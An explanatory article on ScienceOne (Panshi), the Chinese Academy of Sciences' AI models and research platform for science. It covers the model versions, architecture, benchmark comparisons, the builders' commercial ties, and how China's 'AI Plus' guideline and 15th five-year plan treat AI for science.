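# ScienceOne: the Chinese Academy of Sciences' AI model for scientific research

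## What ScienceOne is, who builds it and the terms needed

ScienceOne (磐石, or Panshi, Chinese for "massive rock") is a family of AI models and research tools for scientific work. The Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS), a state body directly under China's central government with more than a hundred research institutes, runs the project. These institutes develop ScienceOne and are its main users. The models answer scientific questions, estimate the properties of molecules and materials, predict the shapes of proteins, and draw or edit scientific images. An online platform adds programs that search the literature and operate scientific software. On Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, the ScienceOne team describes the models and platform together as an operating system for "AI + science". China also calls for AI in research in its 15th five-year plan, the national development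 plan for 2026–2030.

The case for a separate scientific model is that general models (all-purpose ones such as GPT, Gemini or Claude) serve researchers badly. Zhang Jiajun of the CAS Institute of Automation made this argument in an interview for Li Xundian's *中国科学院发布“磐石100”模型体系* (2026), a Global Times article. He argued that general models chat and write well enough, but make factual errors in research and cannot interpret particle signals, astronomical spectra or cell data.

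### Names and versions

The name ScienceOne has referred to both a platform and an AI model. China Daily (2025) reported the platform's unveiling on 29 April 2025, and Lu Chengkuan's *智能科研平台ScienceOne发布* (2025) described its two products, an assistant for reading literature and a dispatcher for scientific software. The model followed on 26 July, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *China Unveils the ScienceOne AI Model to Accelerate Scientific Research* (2025). Later releases added a number or a suffix to the name.

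| Date | Name | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| 29 April 2025 | ScienceOne (platform) | Literature assistant and tool dispatcher |
| 26 July 2025 | ScienceOne, or Panshi | First foundation model, the joint work of twelve CAS institutes |
| April 2026 | S1-VL | Model for text and images with 32 billion parameters |
| 28 April 2026 | ScienceOne 100, or Panshi 100 | The foundation model (version 1.5 PRO) plus eight models for particular disciplines |
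| June 2026 | S1-Omni-Image | S1-VL joined to an image generator, for drawing and editing scientific images |
| 17 July 2026 | ScienceOne Omni, S1-Omni or Panshi 2.0 | Second version of the foundation model, with S1-VL at its core |

ScienceOne 100 is a collection of models. Xinhua's *Chinese Academy of Sciences Unveils AI Model System for Scientific Research* (2026) lists its eight disciplines: mathematics, physics, materials science, astronomy, environmental science, aerospace, geosciences and biology. Li also reports more than a hundred narrower models for single research tasks. The version numbers refer to the foundation model beneath the collection.

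Coverage of the July 2026 launch mixed up the model names. The model launched in July 2025 was called ScienceOne, but Xinhua's *China Launches Upgraded ScienceOne Omni Scientific Foundation Model* (2026) calls it "ScienceOne Omni". Omni is the English name of Panshi 2.0, and *赛思极限CEO徐楠*, from the news site iFeng Tech (凤凰网科技, 2026), uses both names for the same model. Intern-S1-Pro, another science model that can be confused with ScienceOne, comes from a different institution, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model*, 2026).

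Omni and S1-Omni-Image are both built on S1-VL, which is built on Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. *S1-VL* (2026) states that the ScienceOne team left Qwen's architecture unchanged. The team contributed the further training, the scientific data and the parts it attached afterwards, but a good deal of Omni's general ability comes from Alibaba's work.

### The basic terms, with aspirin as the example

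Chemists can write a molecule as a line of text in a notation called SMILES. Aspirin, for example, is `CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O`. Each C or c is a carbon atom and each O is an oxygen atom. The equals sign marks a double bond, parentheses enclose a side branch, and the two 1s show where the ring of six carbons closes. The notation leaves out the hydrogen atoms, which a chemist can fill in. A model that handles text can therefore take a molecule as input without special components.

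A **foundation model** is a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which in S1-VL are 32 billion numbers, until the model predicts text well. If a chemist enters the aspirin string and asks how well the substance dissolves in water, the model splits the text into short pieces, called tokens, and produces a reply one token at a time. It would process a question about a crystal or a protein the same way.

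To get from a question to a reply, the model computes for every token a **hidden state**, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. In S1-VL-32B, each list has 5,120 entries, according to *S1-Omni-Image* (2026). The first C in the aspirin string and the C of the acid group near its end have different hidden states because different text precedes each.

Hidden states can hold information about an answer before the model has written any of it. *S1-Omni* (2026), the technical paper on Omni, reports that the team estimated chemical properties from an average of hidden states. The typical (root-mean-square) error was 0.908 when the average covered only the molecule and the question, and 1.663 when it also included the reasoning and answer the model then wrote. The paper attributes the larger error to the later states, which mix the chemistry with wording and length.

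A **decoder** turns hidden states into an output. An ordinary language model has one for words, so it would give aspirin's solubility by writing out digits as text. Omni has further decoders for other kinds of result, and the one for properties is very simple. It averages the hidden states of the molecule and the question into a single list *h*, multiplies each entry by a weight learned in training, and adds up the products:

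ŷ = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₅₁₂₀h₅₁₂₀ + b

Here ŷ is the estimate and b is a constant. The decoder uses the same weights for every property. If the chemist asks about toxicity instead of solubility, the estimate changes because the wording of the question changes *h*. Other decoders return atomic positions or an image.

An **agent** is a model that plans steps and calls tools or instruments to carry out a task. If asked for a relative of aspirin that dissolves better, an agent might search the literature, write candidate strings, send each to a program that estimates solubility, and return a ranked list. The tool dispatcher of April 2025 worked this way. In Lu's example, a researcher asks the foundation model to complete a protein sequence, and the model identifies the request and calls the software for it.

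### Three routes in AI for science

AI for science means using AI in research, from reading papers to predicting properties and running experiments. *S1-Omni* divides earlier work in the field into three routes, and this division explains what the team wanted Omni to do.

Specialist models handle one kind of scientific object or task. AlphaFold 3 predicts the three-dimensional structure of complexes in which proteins join with DNA, RNA, small molecules or ions. ESM3 generates protein sequences, structures and functions, and DiffSpectra works out a molecule's structure from its spectra. Designers build domain knowledge into these models, which give accurate and scientifically valid results on their target tasks but have a narrow scope. AlphaFold 3 can predict how aspirin binds to a protein but not how well the drug dissolves, so a laboratory that needs both predictions has to use two models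 with different input conventions.

General models with scientific tools are more flexible. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind and Anthropic's Claude Science, both from 2026, combine a language model with agents, scientific software and automated workflows. They are good at organising work, such as analysing literature, processing data and picking the right specialist program for a step. *S1-Omni* objects that the scientific knowledge stays largely in the tools and the workflow instead of becoming part of the model.

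How much that matters depends on the problem. A chemist who wants one number for aspirin may not care whether the model produced it from its own weights or called a separate program, and a separate program is easier to check and replace. The objection is stronger when a researcher must weigh several kinds of evidence together, such as a spectrum, a proposed structure and a rule of chemistry, and no existing tool does so. The paper's experiments do not settle the point, because on molecules, materials and proteins they include GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro as general-purpose comparisons but leave out GPT-Rosalind and Claude Science.

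Scientific language models treat the objects that scientists study as a kind of text. NatureLM represents small molecules, proteins, RNA and materials as sequences in one language. LOGOS uses a grammar that also covers spatial constraints and interactions, while BioMatrix puts biological sequences, structures and ordinary language into one set of tokens. Such a model can process aspirin's SMILES string alongside the sequence of a protein that aspirin acts on, and training on one type of object may help with another. But a common notation does not include the scientific laws that govern these objects. The SMILES string does not state that a carbon atom forms four bonds, or why an acid group affects solubility. According to *S1-Omni*, how to bring such laws and experts' working knowledge into the training of these models is an open problem.

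Omni is meant to combine the advantages of all three in one model. It has a shared core and decoders for specialised results, and its training examples follow experts' lines of reasoning. The team's slogan for this is 通专一体, roughly "general and specialist in one". Because the classification comes from a team offering a fourth approach, it separates the other three more sharply than practice does, including the team's own. For example, the agent-building part of ScienceOne 100 follows the general-model-with-tools approach, with more than 2,000 research tools according to Xinhua. The 2025 model incorporated AlphaFold, and Omni uses components from specialist models, including the protein model ESM2.

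### The builders and their interests

The CAS Institute of Automation in Beijing leads the project, and its deputy director Zeng Dajun heads the team. Zhao Guangli (2026) describes the division of work in *“磐石”1周年*, an article in China Science Daily. Wenge AI (中科闻歌), a company founded by scientists from the institute, trains the foundation model and builds the agents that review literature and assess research ideas. Zidong Taichu (中科紫东太初) builds the tools and the "agent factory", which researchers use to assemble their own agents. CAS's computer network centre and its science library supply computing power, data and texts. At least ten other institutions, in fields from high-energy physics to zoology, train models and agents for their own disciplines. Huawei, Hygon and 思朗科技 contribute computing hardware. A CAS strategic research programme and a Beijing city science programme support the project.

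Wenge's part is large enough that two of the papers credit it. *S1-Omni* credits ScienceOne AI and Wenge AI, and *S1-Omni-Image* credits XScience Lab and Wenge AI, while *S1-VL* credits only ScienceOne AI. The public description of the S1-Omni-Image model mentions only "the ScienceOne team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences" as developer.

Wenge sells data analysis and decision support to companies and public bodies. According to *歷史及公司架構*, the history chapter of Wenge AI's draft Hong Kong listing document of April 2026, the Institute of Automation approved a plan by several of its scientists to set up the company in January 2017, under a national policy of turning research results into businesses. KrASIA's *WengAI targets Hong Kong IPO after confidential filing* names the founders as Wang Lei, Luo Yin and Zeng Dajun. The listing document shows that after a financing round in June 2025, "Professor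 Zeng" held 2.42% of the shares and the institute's wholly owned investment company held 5.82%.

Wenge AI opened subscriptions for its Hong Kong IPO on 17 June 2026 at HK$60.7 a share, valuing the company at HK$10.5 billion (US$1.3 billion), as Cheng Zi reported in *Wenge AI gears up for Hong Kong IPO*. Wenge AI (2026) told the exchange that it expected to list on 26 June, three weeks before the launch of Omni. At the offer price, Zeng's 3.8 million shares would be worth about HK$233 million and the institute's 9.2 million about HK$559 million, if neither had sold any since June 2025.

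Xu Nan also has two roles, as a researcher at the Institute of Automation and as chief executive of a company, 赛思极限 (Saisi Jixian). Xu presented version 2.0 at its launch on 17 July 2026 and co-wrote *S1-Omni-Image* with three others. iFeng Tech reported that Xu spoke about Omni again two days after the launch, at an event where Wenge was releasing its own commercial products.

Li Linjing, a core member of the team, told Zhao that ScienceOne has never competed on parameter count or sought commercial return, and has aimed only for AI that understands science and serves scientists. There is some support for this. The team released Omni's weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use them free of charge, and the milestones in Wenge AI's listing document, which run to 2025, do not include ScienceOne. But a free model can still bring reputation and experience to the company that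 trains it, and the listing document shows that the project's leader and lead institute are among that company's shareholders.

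## April to December 2025: a research platform and a first model

More than 200 people from six institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (中国科学院) began work on ScienceOne's foundation model in early 2025, according to the academy's slides of 26 August 2025. The platform came out in April, before the model, with the literature assistant S1-Literature and the tool dispatcher S1-ToolChain. Yan Dongjie reported in *ScienceOne AI platform to accelerate scientific breakthroughs* (2025) that the team planned to open part of the technology to outsiders later that year.

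### S1-Literature

A researcher gives S1-Literature a topic in a short instruction. The program searches a large Chinese database of scientific literature and open sources online. It then draws up an outline, goes through a thousand or more papers in one pass and writes the review. It can also help someone study a single paper by drawing a mind map, tracing citations and picking out the main technical steps. At launch it covered mathematics, physics and materials science, and Lu reported plans to extend it to every discipline.

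By July the program had access to 170 million papers. The Chinese Academy of Sciences claimed that literature work that used to take three to five days now took 20 minutes, but did not describe the task or how it was timed.

According to the slides, S1-Literature scored 0.923 out of 1 on a measure of how closely its headings match those in outlines written by people. Its outlines also scored 4.496 out of 5 for structure, coverage, relevance and critical judgement. Both scores cover only the outline, and a review with the headings an expert would choose can still misreport the papers under them, so a researcher would need to check the draft before relying on it. In a preliminary assessment, the team rated the text itself as close to the level of a graduate student.

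### S1-ToolChain

S1-ToolChain divides the protein request from the April launch among different models and tools. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. The foundation model first identifies the request as one to fill a gap in a sequence. A separate model, which the team developed for sequences, then analyses the structure of the string. S1-ToolChain uses this analysis to plan the remaining steps, and calls the scientific tools and models that fill in the missing letters. The quality of the answer therefore depends largely on the specialist programs that the language model selects.

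Lu counted nearly 300 tools at launch, while Xinhua's *Chinese Institute Launches AI-powered Research Platform "ScienceOne"* (2025) reported over 300. The tools include programs for optimisation, simulation and solving differential equations.

The August slides show a longer job, which the team worked on with the CAS Institute of Zoology. The aim was to find out how a mutation might cause centronuclear myopathy, an inherited muscle disease. The work had seven steps:

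1. Search databases for known interactions between proteins.
2. Find proteins that interact with the one under study.
3. Model their structures and simulate the interaction on a computer.
4. Search the literature for links between the mutation and disease.
5. Use X-Cell, a model of the cell, to analyse how the mutation changes the interaction.
6. Use X-Cell again to analyse the network of genes involved in the disease.
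7. Test the result in a laboratory.

The slides hide the names of the proteins, which makes the case a useful picture of the workflow but prevents outsiders from repeating it.

With hundreds of tools available, a program of this kind has to find the right one without filling its working memory with descriptions of the rest. The Institute of Automation described one solution in *S1-NexusAgent* (2026), a paper on a later agent that can manage thousands of tools. One component turns the researcher's request into a structured goal. The system then rules out whole categories of tools, such as astronomy software when the task is drug discovery. It compares the remaining descriptions with the current step and loads only the closest matches.

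The later agent also separates planning from execution. A planner keeps track of the goal and hands out one step at a time. A second component writes a short program to call the tools, runs it in an isolated environment, reads the result and tries again if something went wrong. It then reports to the planner, which decides what to do next. The institute chose this design because agents often drift from the original goal during long tasks. The 2025 descriptions of S1-ToolChain do not show how much of this it could already do.

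### The model announced in July

At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 26 July, CAS said that its new foundation model could interpret three types of scientific data besides text: waveforms, spectra and fields. Research papers on narrower models give some idea of what working with each type involves.

A waveform is a measurement that changes over time, such as the brightness of a star. *FLARE* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses brightness records from the Kepler space telescope to forecast stellar flares, which are sudden bursts of energy. Its model combines these records with the star's physical properties and flare history. Several of the researchers work at the Institute of Automation.

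A spectrum records how strongly a substance absorbs, emits or scatters light at different wavelengths, and chemists use it to work out a molecule's structure. This is hard to automate, and the model in *DiffSpectra* (2025) got the complete structure right on its first attempt for only 16.01% of test molecules. The figure was 14.11% when SpecFormer, the component that reads the spectra, was not trained beforehand. The August slides list a component of the same name in ScienceOne's own model for spectra.

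A field has a value at every point in a space or on a surface. ScienceOne's model for fields, UniField, predicts the air pressure on the surface of a vehicle. It takes a set of points that describe the vehicle's shape, together with the conditions of the airflow, which are speed and crosswind for a train or speed and angle of attack for an aircraft. To learn from cars, trains and aircraft together, the model predicts a pressure coefficient:

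Cₚ = (P − P₀) / (½ρV²)

Here P is the pressure at a point, P₀ is a reference such as atmospheric pressure, ρ is the density of the air and V is the speed. Dividing by ½ρV² removes the units and much of the effect of speed, which puts results for a car and an aircraft on a common scale. One part of UniField learns about shapes from all the vehicles, while separate small networks handle each group's airflow conditions.

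*UniField* (2025) reports that training the model on all the vehicles cut its error on trains by more than 50%, compared with training it on trains alone. The slides also advertise a 50% reduction in error, and an answer in seconds where conventional simulation software needs five hours. The reduction in error is relative to other neural networks. The paper's tests use simulation results as the correct answers, and on a public set of car simulations UniField still had a relative error of 19.20%, against 20.05% for the best earlier model. The train data cover only three train shapes, so they give little evidence of how the model would handle a new design.

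CAS combined these models in what it calls a heterogeneous mixture of experts. ScienceOne's router sends a user's question to one of several separate models, whereas the router in an ordinary mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of many sub-networks within the same model. Some of ScienceOne's models are the team's own, such as UniField, and others come from elsewhere, including AlphaFold and MatterGen, a Microsoft model that proposes new materials. When CAS said that ScienceOne understood fields, it was describing a system that included a specialist model for them, so the language model at its centre did not need that ability.

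### S1-Base and how much of it was new

Outsiders could download only the language models. The team released S1-Base under the Apache 2.0 licence in three sizes, with 8 billion, 32 billion and 671 billion parameters. In September 2025 ScienceOne's page on Hugging Face listed these three and one other language model, S1-MixReason-8B, but no models for waveforms, spectra or fields.

All three sizes of S1-Base started as other companies' open models. The two smaller ones are based on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, according to ScienceOne-AI's *S1-Base* model card (a developer's description of a released model). The largest is based on DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The files in ScienceOne-AI's *S1-Base-32B* still carry the architecture label "qwen3".

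The team further trained the models on 170 million scientific papers, then on millions of examples of scientific reasoning that progressed from school to graduate level. It also used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to answer questions and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a high score. The card does not give the number of tokens or the amount of computing used. If the team used full papers of about 6,000 tokens each, the total would be roughly a trillion tokens, but abstracts alone would be far fewer.

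ScienceOne also had access to 90 petabytes of scientific data, according to *AI+科学技术让发现提速、转化提效、方法可证* (2025), a news item in the Chinese science journal 科技导报. The card mentions only papers and reasoning examples as training material for S1-Base, so the larger figure is weak evidence of what the language models learned.

The test scores in the table give a better idea of what the extra training achieved. They come from two later model cards, ScienceOne-AI's *S1-Base-1.5-8B-128K* and *S1-Base-1.5-32B-128K*. The table includes Intern-S1-mini, a Shanghai AI Laboratory model that also started as Qwen3-8B. Higher scores are better.

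| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | S1-Base-8B | Intern-S1-mini | Qwen3-32B | S1-Base-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 60.86 | 63.01 | 65.97 | 66.04 | 69.44 |
| ChemBench (chemistry) | 57.79 | 62.74 | 57.54 | 61.81 | 63.60 |
| LLM-MSE (materials) | 83.51 | 88.50 | 78.65 | 88.50 | 91.26 |
| LAB bench (biology) | 26.52 | 37.63 | 29.11 | 34.45 | 41.52 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 74.60 | 75.42 | 85.00 | 80.63 | 81.25 |
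| IFEval (following instructions) | 85.00 | 70.42 | 83.00 | 85.00 | 76.53 |
| CLongEval (long texts) | 33.62 | 27.51 | 32.82 | 47.71 | 44.97 |

The extra training helped most in biology and hardly at all on the AIME mathematics test. It also made the models worse at following instructions and reading long texts, both of which matter for a tool that has to read papers and write to a user's specifications. The team corrected this in version 1.5. The 32-billion-parameter model's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, rose to 86.88, and the model could read texts of up to 128,000 tokens, up from about 32,000. But its biology score fell to 36.18, which removed most of the earlier gain over Qwen.

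The August slides give averages over 15 scientific and mathematical benchmarks for models called S1-Base Lite, Pro and Ultra, which presumably correspond to the three sizes. Lite scored 65.18 against 56.70 for Qwen3-8B, and Pro scored 68.91 against 63.91 for Qwen3-32B. Ultra had the highest score in the comparison, 72.26, but DeepSeek-R1-0528, a version of the model it started from, scored 71.06. The gain shrinks from 8.5 points to 5.0 and then 1.2 as the starting model gets stronger, so most of Ultra's performance came from DeepSeek's work.

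ScienceOne had a much larger lead over DeepSeek on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by experts. It scored 40.44, compared with 17.7 for DeepSeek-R1-0528 and 44.4 for Grok-4 Heavy. However, ScienceOne could use tools in this test and DeepSeek's model could not, so the result reflects the whole system, including its tools, and does not show how much the scientific training contributed.

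### Intern-S1 and a different technical path

The Shanghai AI Laboratory published Intern-S1 in August 2025. It too started with an Alibaba model, Qwen3-235B, but the laboratory changed how the model takes in scientific data. Including an added component for images, Intern-S1 has 241 billion parameters and uses 28 billion of them for each token.

The laboratory continued the model's basic training on 5 trillion tokens, more than 2.5 trillion of them scientific. Finding that much scientific material was a large part of the work. According to *Intern-S1* (2025), only about 2% of the pages in unfiltered web data belonged to the scientific fields the team wanted, and the team's filters raised the share to over 50%. The team also extracted text from PDFs page by page. Because equations and symbols often came out wrong, it combined software that needs little computing power with software that needs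 more.

Intern-S1 treats molecules differently from ordinary text. In most language models, the C in aspirin's SMILES string starts with the same numerical representation as the C in a DNA sequence or in option C of an exam question, so the meaning most common in training can dominate the others. Intern-S1 first detects which parts of the input are molecules or proteins, then splits them into tokens by separate rules and gives those tokens their own representations. On SMILES strings, this method fits up to 70% more characters into each token than those of the models it was compared with, which reduces computation.

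Another component of Intern-S1 takes in raw measurements over time, such as seismic waves, gravitational waves and the brightness of stars. It compresses them into a form the language model can process alongside text, whereas ScienceOne passed such data to a separate model. After the basic training, the Shanghai team applied reinforcement learning to more than 1,000 kinds of task at once. Rules and checking programs scored the answers where possible, and a separate model judged open-ended writing.

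CAS could add AlphaFold to ScienceOne without retraining the language model, and could replace AlphaFold later. The Shanghai laboratory had to train Intern-S1 to use each new type of data, but the model could then apply what it had learned from other types.

The scores in the table do not show which approach is better. S1-Base-8B and Intern-S1-mini were built from the same Qwen model. S1-Base-8B scored higher in chemistry, materials and biology, but lower on GPQA, mathematics and following instructions. The ScienceOne team published these scores. The tests use text, so they do not measure Intern-S1's ability to handle images or waveforms. In April 2026, the same team's *S1-VL* reported that its new model beat the full Intern-S1 on six of eight benchmarks, but the new model was built on a different Alibaba model. By then the Shanghai laboratory had moved to a much larger model with a trillion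 parameters, which *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) describes as covering more than 100 specialised scientific tasks.

### Version 1.5 in November

CAS presented version 1.5 of the ScienceOne platform on 9 November 2025 at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. Shuai Junquan and Chu Erjia's *中科院发布“磐石V1.5”* (2025), a report for the state broadcaster CCTV, describes three tools that the team had built with other institutes, including one that estimates the physical properties of stars and another that calculates air pressure on trains and aircraft.

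The third, S1-MatAgent, designs materials by reading the literature, running calculations and improving candidate recipes. In a search for alloys that help produce hydrogen, it narrowed 20 million possible recipes to 13 in 30 minutes, a job that CAS said would normally take months. The report calls the 13 materials high-performing but gives no laboratory measurements for them.

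## August 2025 to March 2026: AI for science in the 15th five-year plan

ScienceOne came before the national policies that the press now links to it. CAS announced the first model on 26 July 2025. China's cabinet, the State Council, released its "AI Plus" guideline on 26 August, and the national legislature approved the five-year plan for 2026–2030 on 12 March 2026. Both documents call for AI models for science, so they gave political backing to work CAS had already begun.

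### How AI for science became a state priority

*Inside China's "AI for Science" Strategy* (Goodrich, 2026), an article from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC), describes a policy that scientists started and government bodies later took over. E Weinan, a member of CAS who taught at Princeton for 25 years, coined the term "AI for science" in 2018. China's first research institute for the subject opened in Beijing in 2021.

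In March 2023 the Ministry of Science and Technology and the National Natural Science Foundation, which funds basic research, launched a national programme for AI-driven research. The foundation invited proposals for basic algorithms that models for science could use. Xu Bo, director of the CAS Institute of Automation, which leads ScienceOne, supported the programme, writing that AI for science was critical to the competitiveness of basic research. Goodrich adds that the ministry had a practical reason to be involved, since technology companies held much of the country's AI capacity and the ministry could help research institutes get access to it.

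A 2024 plan for materials science shows what such support could look like. In it, three government bodies proposed a national data centre in Beijing and an online platform with papers, datasets and AI models for the field. ScienceOne's platform combines the same elements for many disciplines.

Goodrich calls AI for science a strategic priority of China's top leaders, but the evidence for their personal interest is indirect. In February 2025 Gao Wen, who directs a state-backed AI laboratory, repeated in the People's Daily President Xi Jinping's remark that AI would lead the current technological revolution, but that remark was about AI as a whole. Xi also met Zhang Linfeng, president of the AI for Science Institute in Beijing, who was one of a handful of technology leaders present when Xi visited a technology district. The guideline and the plan are better evidence that AI for science is a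 priority, because they are written government commitments.

### The "AI Plus" guideline of August 2025

The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) went to every provincial government and ministry. It covers six areas: science and technology, industry, consumption, living standards, public administration and international cooperation. The part on science and technology has three sections.

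The first section, on faster discovery, calls for the development and use of large scientific models (in the Chinese original, 加快科学大模型建设应用), for AI in research platforms and major facilities, and for open, shared datasets. One purpose is to improve the processing of "complex cross-modal scientific data", meaning data of different kinds, such as a spectrum and a written description of the same sample. This is the closest match to ScienceOne, whose first model combined text with waveforms, spectra and fields.

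The second section is about turning discoveries into products, with biomanufacturing, quantum technology and 6G mobile networks as examples. The third covers philosophy and the social sciences, where the State Council wants researchers and computers to work together more closely and also wants research on how AI affects human judgement and ethics.

Later sections on models, data and computing power apply to all six areas. The most useful measure for a project like ScienceOne, which trained its language models on 170 million papers, may be a promise to make copyrighted material from publicly funded projects available for AI, within the law. Other measures support AI chips, very large computing clusters and a national network to share computing power. The State Council also warns of AI systems whose workings nobody can inspect, and of hallucinations, or false statements that a model presents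 as fact.

The government wants the use of AI agents and new smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but the guideline has no numerical targets for science. The government also promises more public funding for AI without giving a sum. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the government's planning agency, coordinates the whole initiative, while AI for science falls under the science ministry, according to Goodrich.

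ScienceOne does not appear in the guideline. The journal 科技导报 chose it as an example of a large scientific model in a news item about the document, along with Intern-S1 and other work from the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

### What a five-year plan is and whom it binds

China has made five-year plans since 1953. The current plan, the fifteenth, sets out what the state intends to do and what government bodies should work on first. It covers all of national policy, from grain harvests and childcare to defence. Harris (2026), in *Plenums and Plans in China*, judges the plan sturdy in some respects and weak or empty in others.

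The Communist Party sets the plan's direction before the legislature votes on it. In October 2025 the Party's Central Committee approved a proposal setting out its priorities for the next five years. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the proposal as highly authoritative and a long list of often unrelated priorities. Officials then turned it into a more detailed outline, which is what people usually mean by "the plan". The National People's Congress, China's legislature, approved the outline at its annual session. According to China Information News (2026), 2,762 of the 2,878 deputies were present.

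The draft's chapters on science changed little during the session. NPC Observer (2026), a website about the legislature, posted the draft that went to the deputies. The final Chinese text adds a clause on tolerating failure in basic research and uses a slightly stronger verb for sharing instruments, journals and scientific data.

On the same day, the legislature passed a law on the plans themselves (Xinhua, *China adopts law on national development planning*, 2026), which took effect at once. Wei (2026), in *Law on National Development Plans*, sets three earlier drafts side by side with the final version. The law's six chapters deal mainly with how officials draft, approve, carry out and supervise a plan (Hubei Daily, 2026). Tong Weidong, a legislative official, told CGTN (2026) that the law would secure the plans' continuity, stability and authority. China Policy's *National Development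 Planning Law* interprets it as part of a longer effort to shift discretion from ministries and local governments to the centre.

Some parts of the plan are more binding than others. The English version, EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, contains a table of 20 national indicators, each marked as binding or "anticipatory". The eight binding indicators cover years of schooling, carbon emissions, clean energy, air, water, forests, grain and energy production. The government assigns responsibility for these to particular bodies. For the anticipatory indicators, it promises mainly to create favourable conditions.

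Goals without an indicator still have some force. Ministries and local governments must draw up detailed measures to carry out the plan and report on their progress to the Party leadership. Provinces must submit their own plans to the NDRC, which checks that they agree with the national one. The central budget gives priority to the major tasks, policies and construction projects in the plan, and the listed construction projects also get faster approval and guaranteed land.

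As a state body, CAS has strong reasons to follow the plan and can cite it when applying for funding. But the plan does not specify which models, disciplines or partners to choose, so lower-level plans, such as those of CAS and the city of Beijing, have to do so.

### The wording on AI in research

The main passage on AI for science is a single sentence in Chinese. It is the first of six items in a box on "AI Plus", and it commits the government to four things:

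1. Explore new ways of doing research and developing technology with AI.
2. Advance the development and use of large scientific models (推进科学大模型研发应用).
3. Build intelligent research platforms (科研智能平台) and high-quality scientific datasets.
4. Combine AI with work in quantum technology, the life sciences, new materials, new energy and 6G.

The Chinese phrases come from the draft that NPC Observer posted, and EUCLERA's English version of the adopted plan matches the draft item by item. But EUCLERA translates 科学大模型 as "large language models in the scientific domain", although the Chinese has no word for language. The Chinese term could also cover models for proteins, spectra or air pressure, so someone who reads only the English might think that the government wants only language models for science.

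The table compares the passages on research in the guideline and the plan, along with their general provisions on computing power.

| Subject | "AI Plus" guideline | Five-year plan |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Faster development and use of large scientific models | Development and use of large scientific models |
| Data | Open, shared datasets and better processing of complex data | High-quality scientific datasets |
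| Platforms | AI in research platforms and major facilities | Intelligent research platforms |
| Computing power | Chips, very large clusters and a national network, with no share reserved for science | Much the same, with a study of whether to build very large clusters |
| Automated laboratories | No explicit mention | No explicit mention |
| Numerical target for AI in science | None | None |

An intelligent research platform could include robots that run experiments, and so could an upgraded research facility. Neither document requires them.

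The plan's general chapter on AI supports general models, models for particular industries, agents, and models that handle several kinds of data. It also promises a system for evaluating what models can do and rules for the fair use of training data. It lists six sectors that need high-quality datasets: energy, transport, manufacturing, education, health care and finance. Science is not on that list, and the plan provides for scientific datasets only in the sentence in the box.

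### Does the plan "prioritize" models for complex scientific problems?

News reports about ScienceOne often connect it with the plan. In *China rolls out AI system to speed scientific research*, a China Daily article on the launch of ScienceOne 100, Li Menghan (2026) wrote that the plan emphasizes "AI Plus", an initiative to process complex scientific data, make research and development more efficient, and help people and machines work together in research.

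That description fits the August 2025 guideline better than the plan. The description's three parts follow the guideline's three sections on science, the last of which concerns philosophy and the social sciences. The plan's sentence on AI for science mentions neither complex data nor complex problems. Li Menghan's account is still defensible because the plan calls for full implementation of "AI Plus". A shorter summary saying that the plan prioritizes AI models for complex scientific problems conflates the two documents.

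It also makes the commitment sound stronger than it is. AI in general is clearly a priority. The draft mentioned it more than 50 times, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence (AI)*, and AI comes first among eight areas of frontier research. But the work listed there is on AI itself, such as chips, basic software, new model designs and security. Science also comes first in the "AI Plus" box, as it did in the guideline, but the chapter around the box has sections on the economy, daily life and government, and none on research.

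The plan's strongest language is about other technologies. It calls for extraordinary measures (超常规措施) to achieve decisive breakthroughs in integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. The list is open-ended, and AI depends on some of these technologies, but it does not include AI models. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), however, reports that China is pledging "extraordinary measures" to become a leader in AI, quantum technology and other fields. The plan does use 超常规 in connection with AI in a passage on universities, where the government plans an exceptional expansion of degree courses in AI and chip technology.

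AI for science has no target, budget or named project of its own in the plan, although some other parts are very specific. They include 500,000 new base stations for an advanced form of 5G, a second phase of China's Spallation Neutron Source (a facility that uses neutrons to study materials) and a third phase of the Jiaolong deep-sea programme. Even the "AI Plus" box has named projects in its item on global cooperation, including a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization and an International AI Application Cooperation Centre. Neither ScienceOne nor any other AI model appears in the chapters on science and AI or in their boxes.

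The nearest target is for national spending on research and development, including by companies, which the government expects to grow by more than 7% a year after inflation. This spending had reached about 3.9 trillion yuan, or 2.8% of a GDP of over 140 trillion yuan, and five years of 7% growth would raise it by 40%. However, the target is anticipatory, meaning that it is not binding, and it is lower than the 9.1% growth the plan gives for 2025. The government also promises basic research a markedly larger share of the total, but sets no figure. Neither promise specifies how much money will go to AI for science.

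The plan arguably makes developing large scientific models a national aim. ScienceOne's backers can therefore cite an official text, but CAS still has to compete for funds with the Shanghai AI Laboratory and any other group that builds such models.

### The official reasons

The government's most direct argument is that AI will make research faster and more productive. The guideline says AI should speed up original discoveries early in a project, which Chinese officials call going "from zero to one", and later shorten the path from a result to a product, or "from 1 to N". It contains no evidence for either effect and no way to measure it. Faster work may also be less original, and Goodrich cites research suggesting that heavy use of AI narrows what scientists study.

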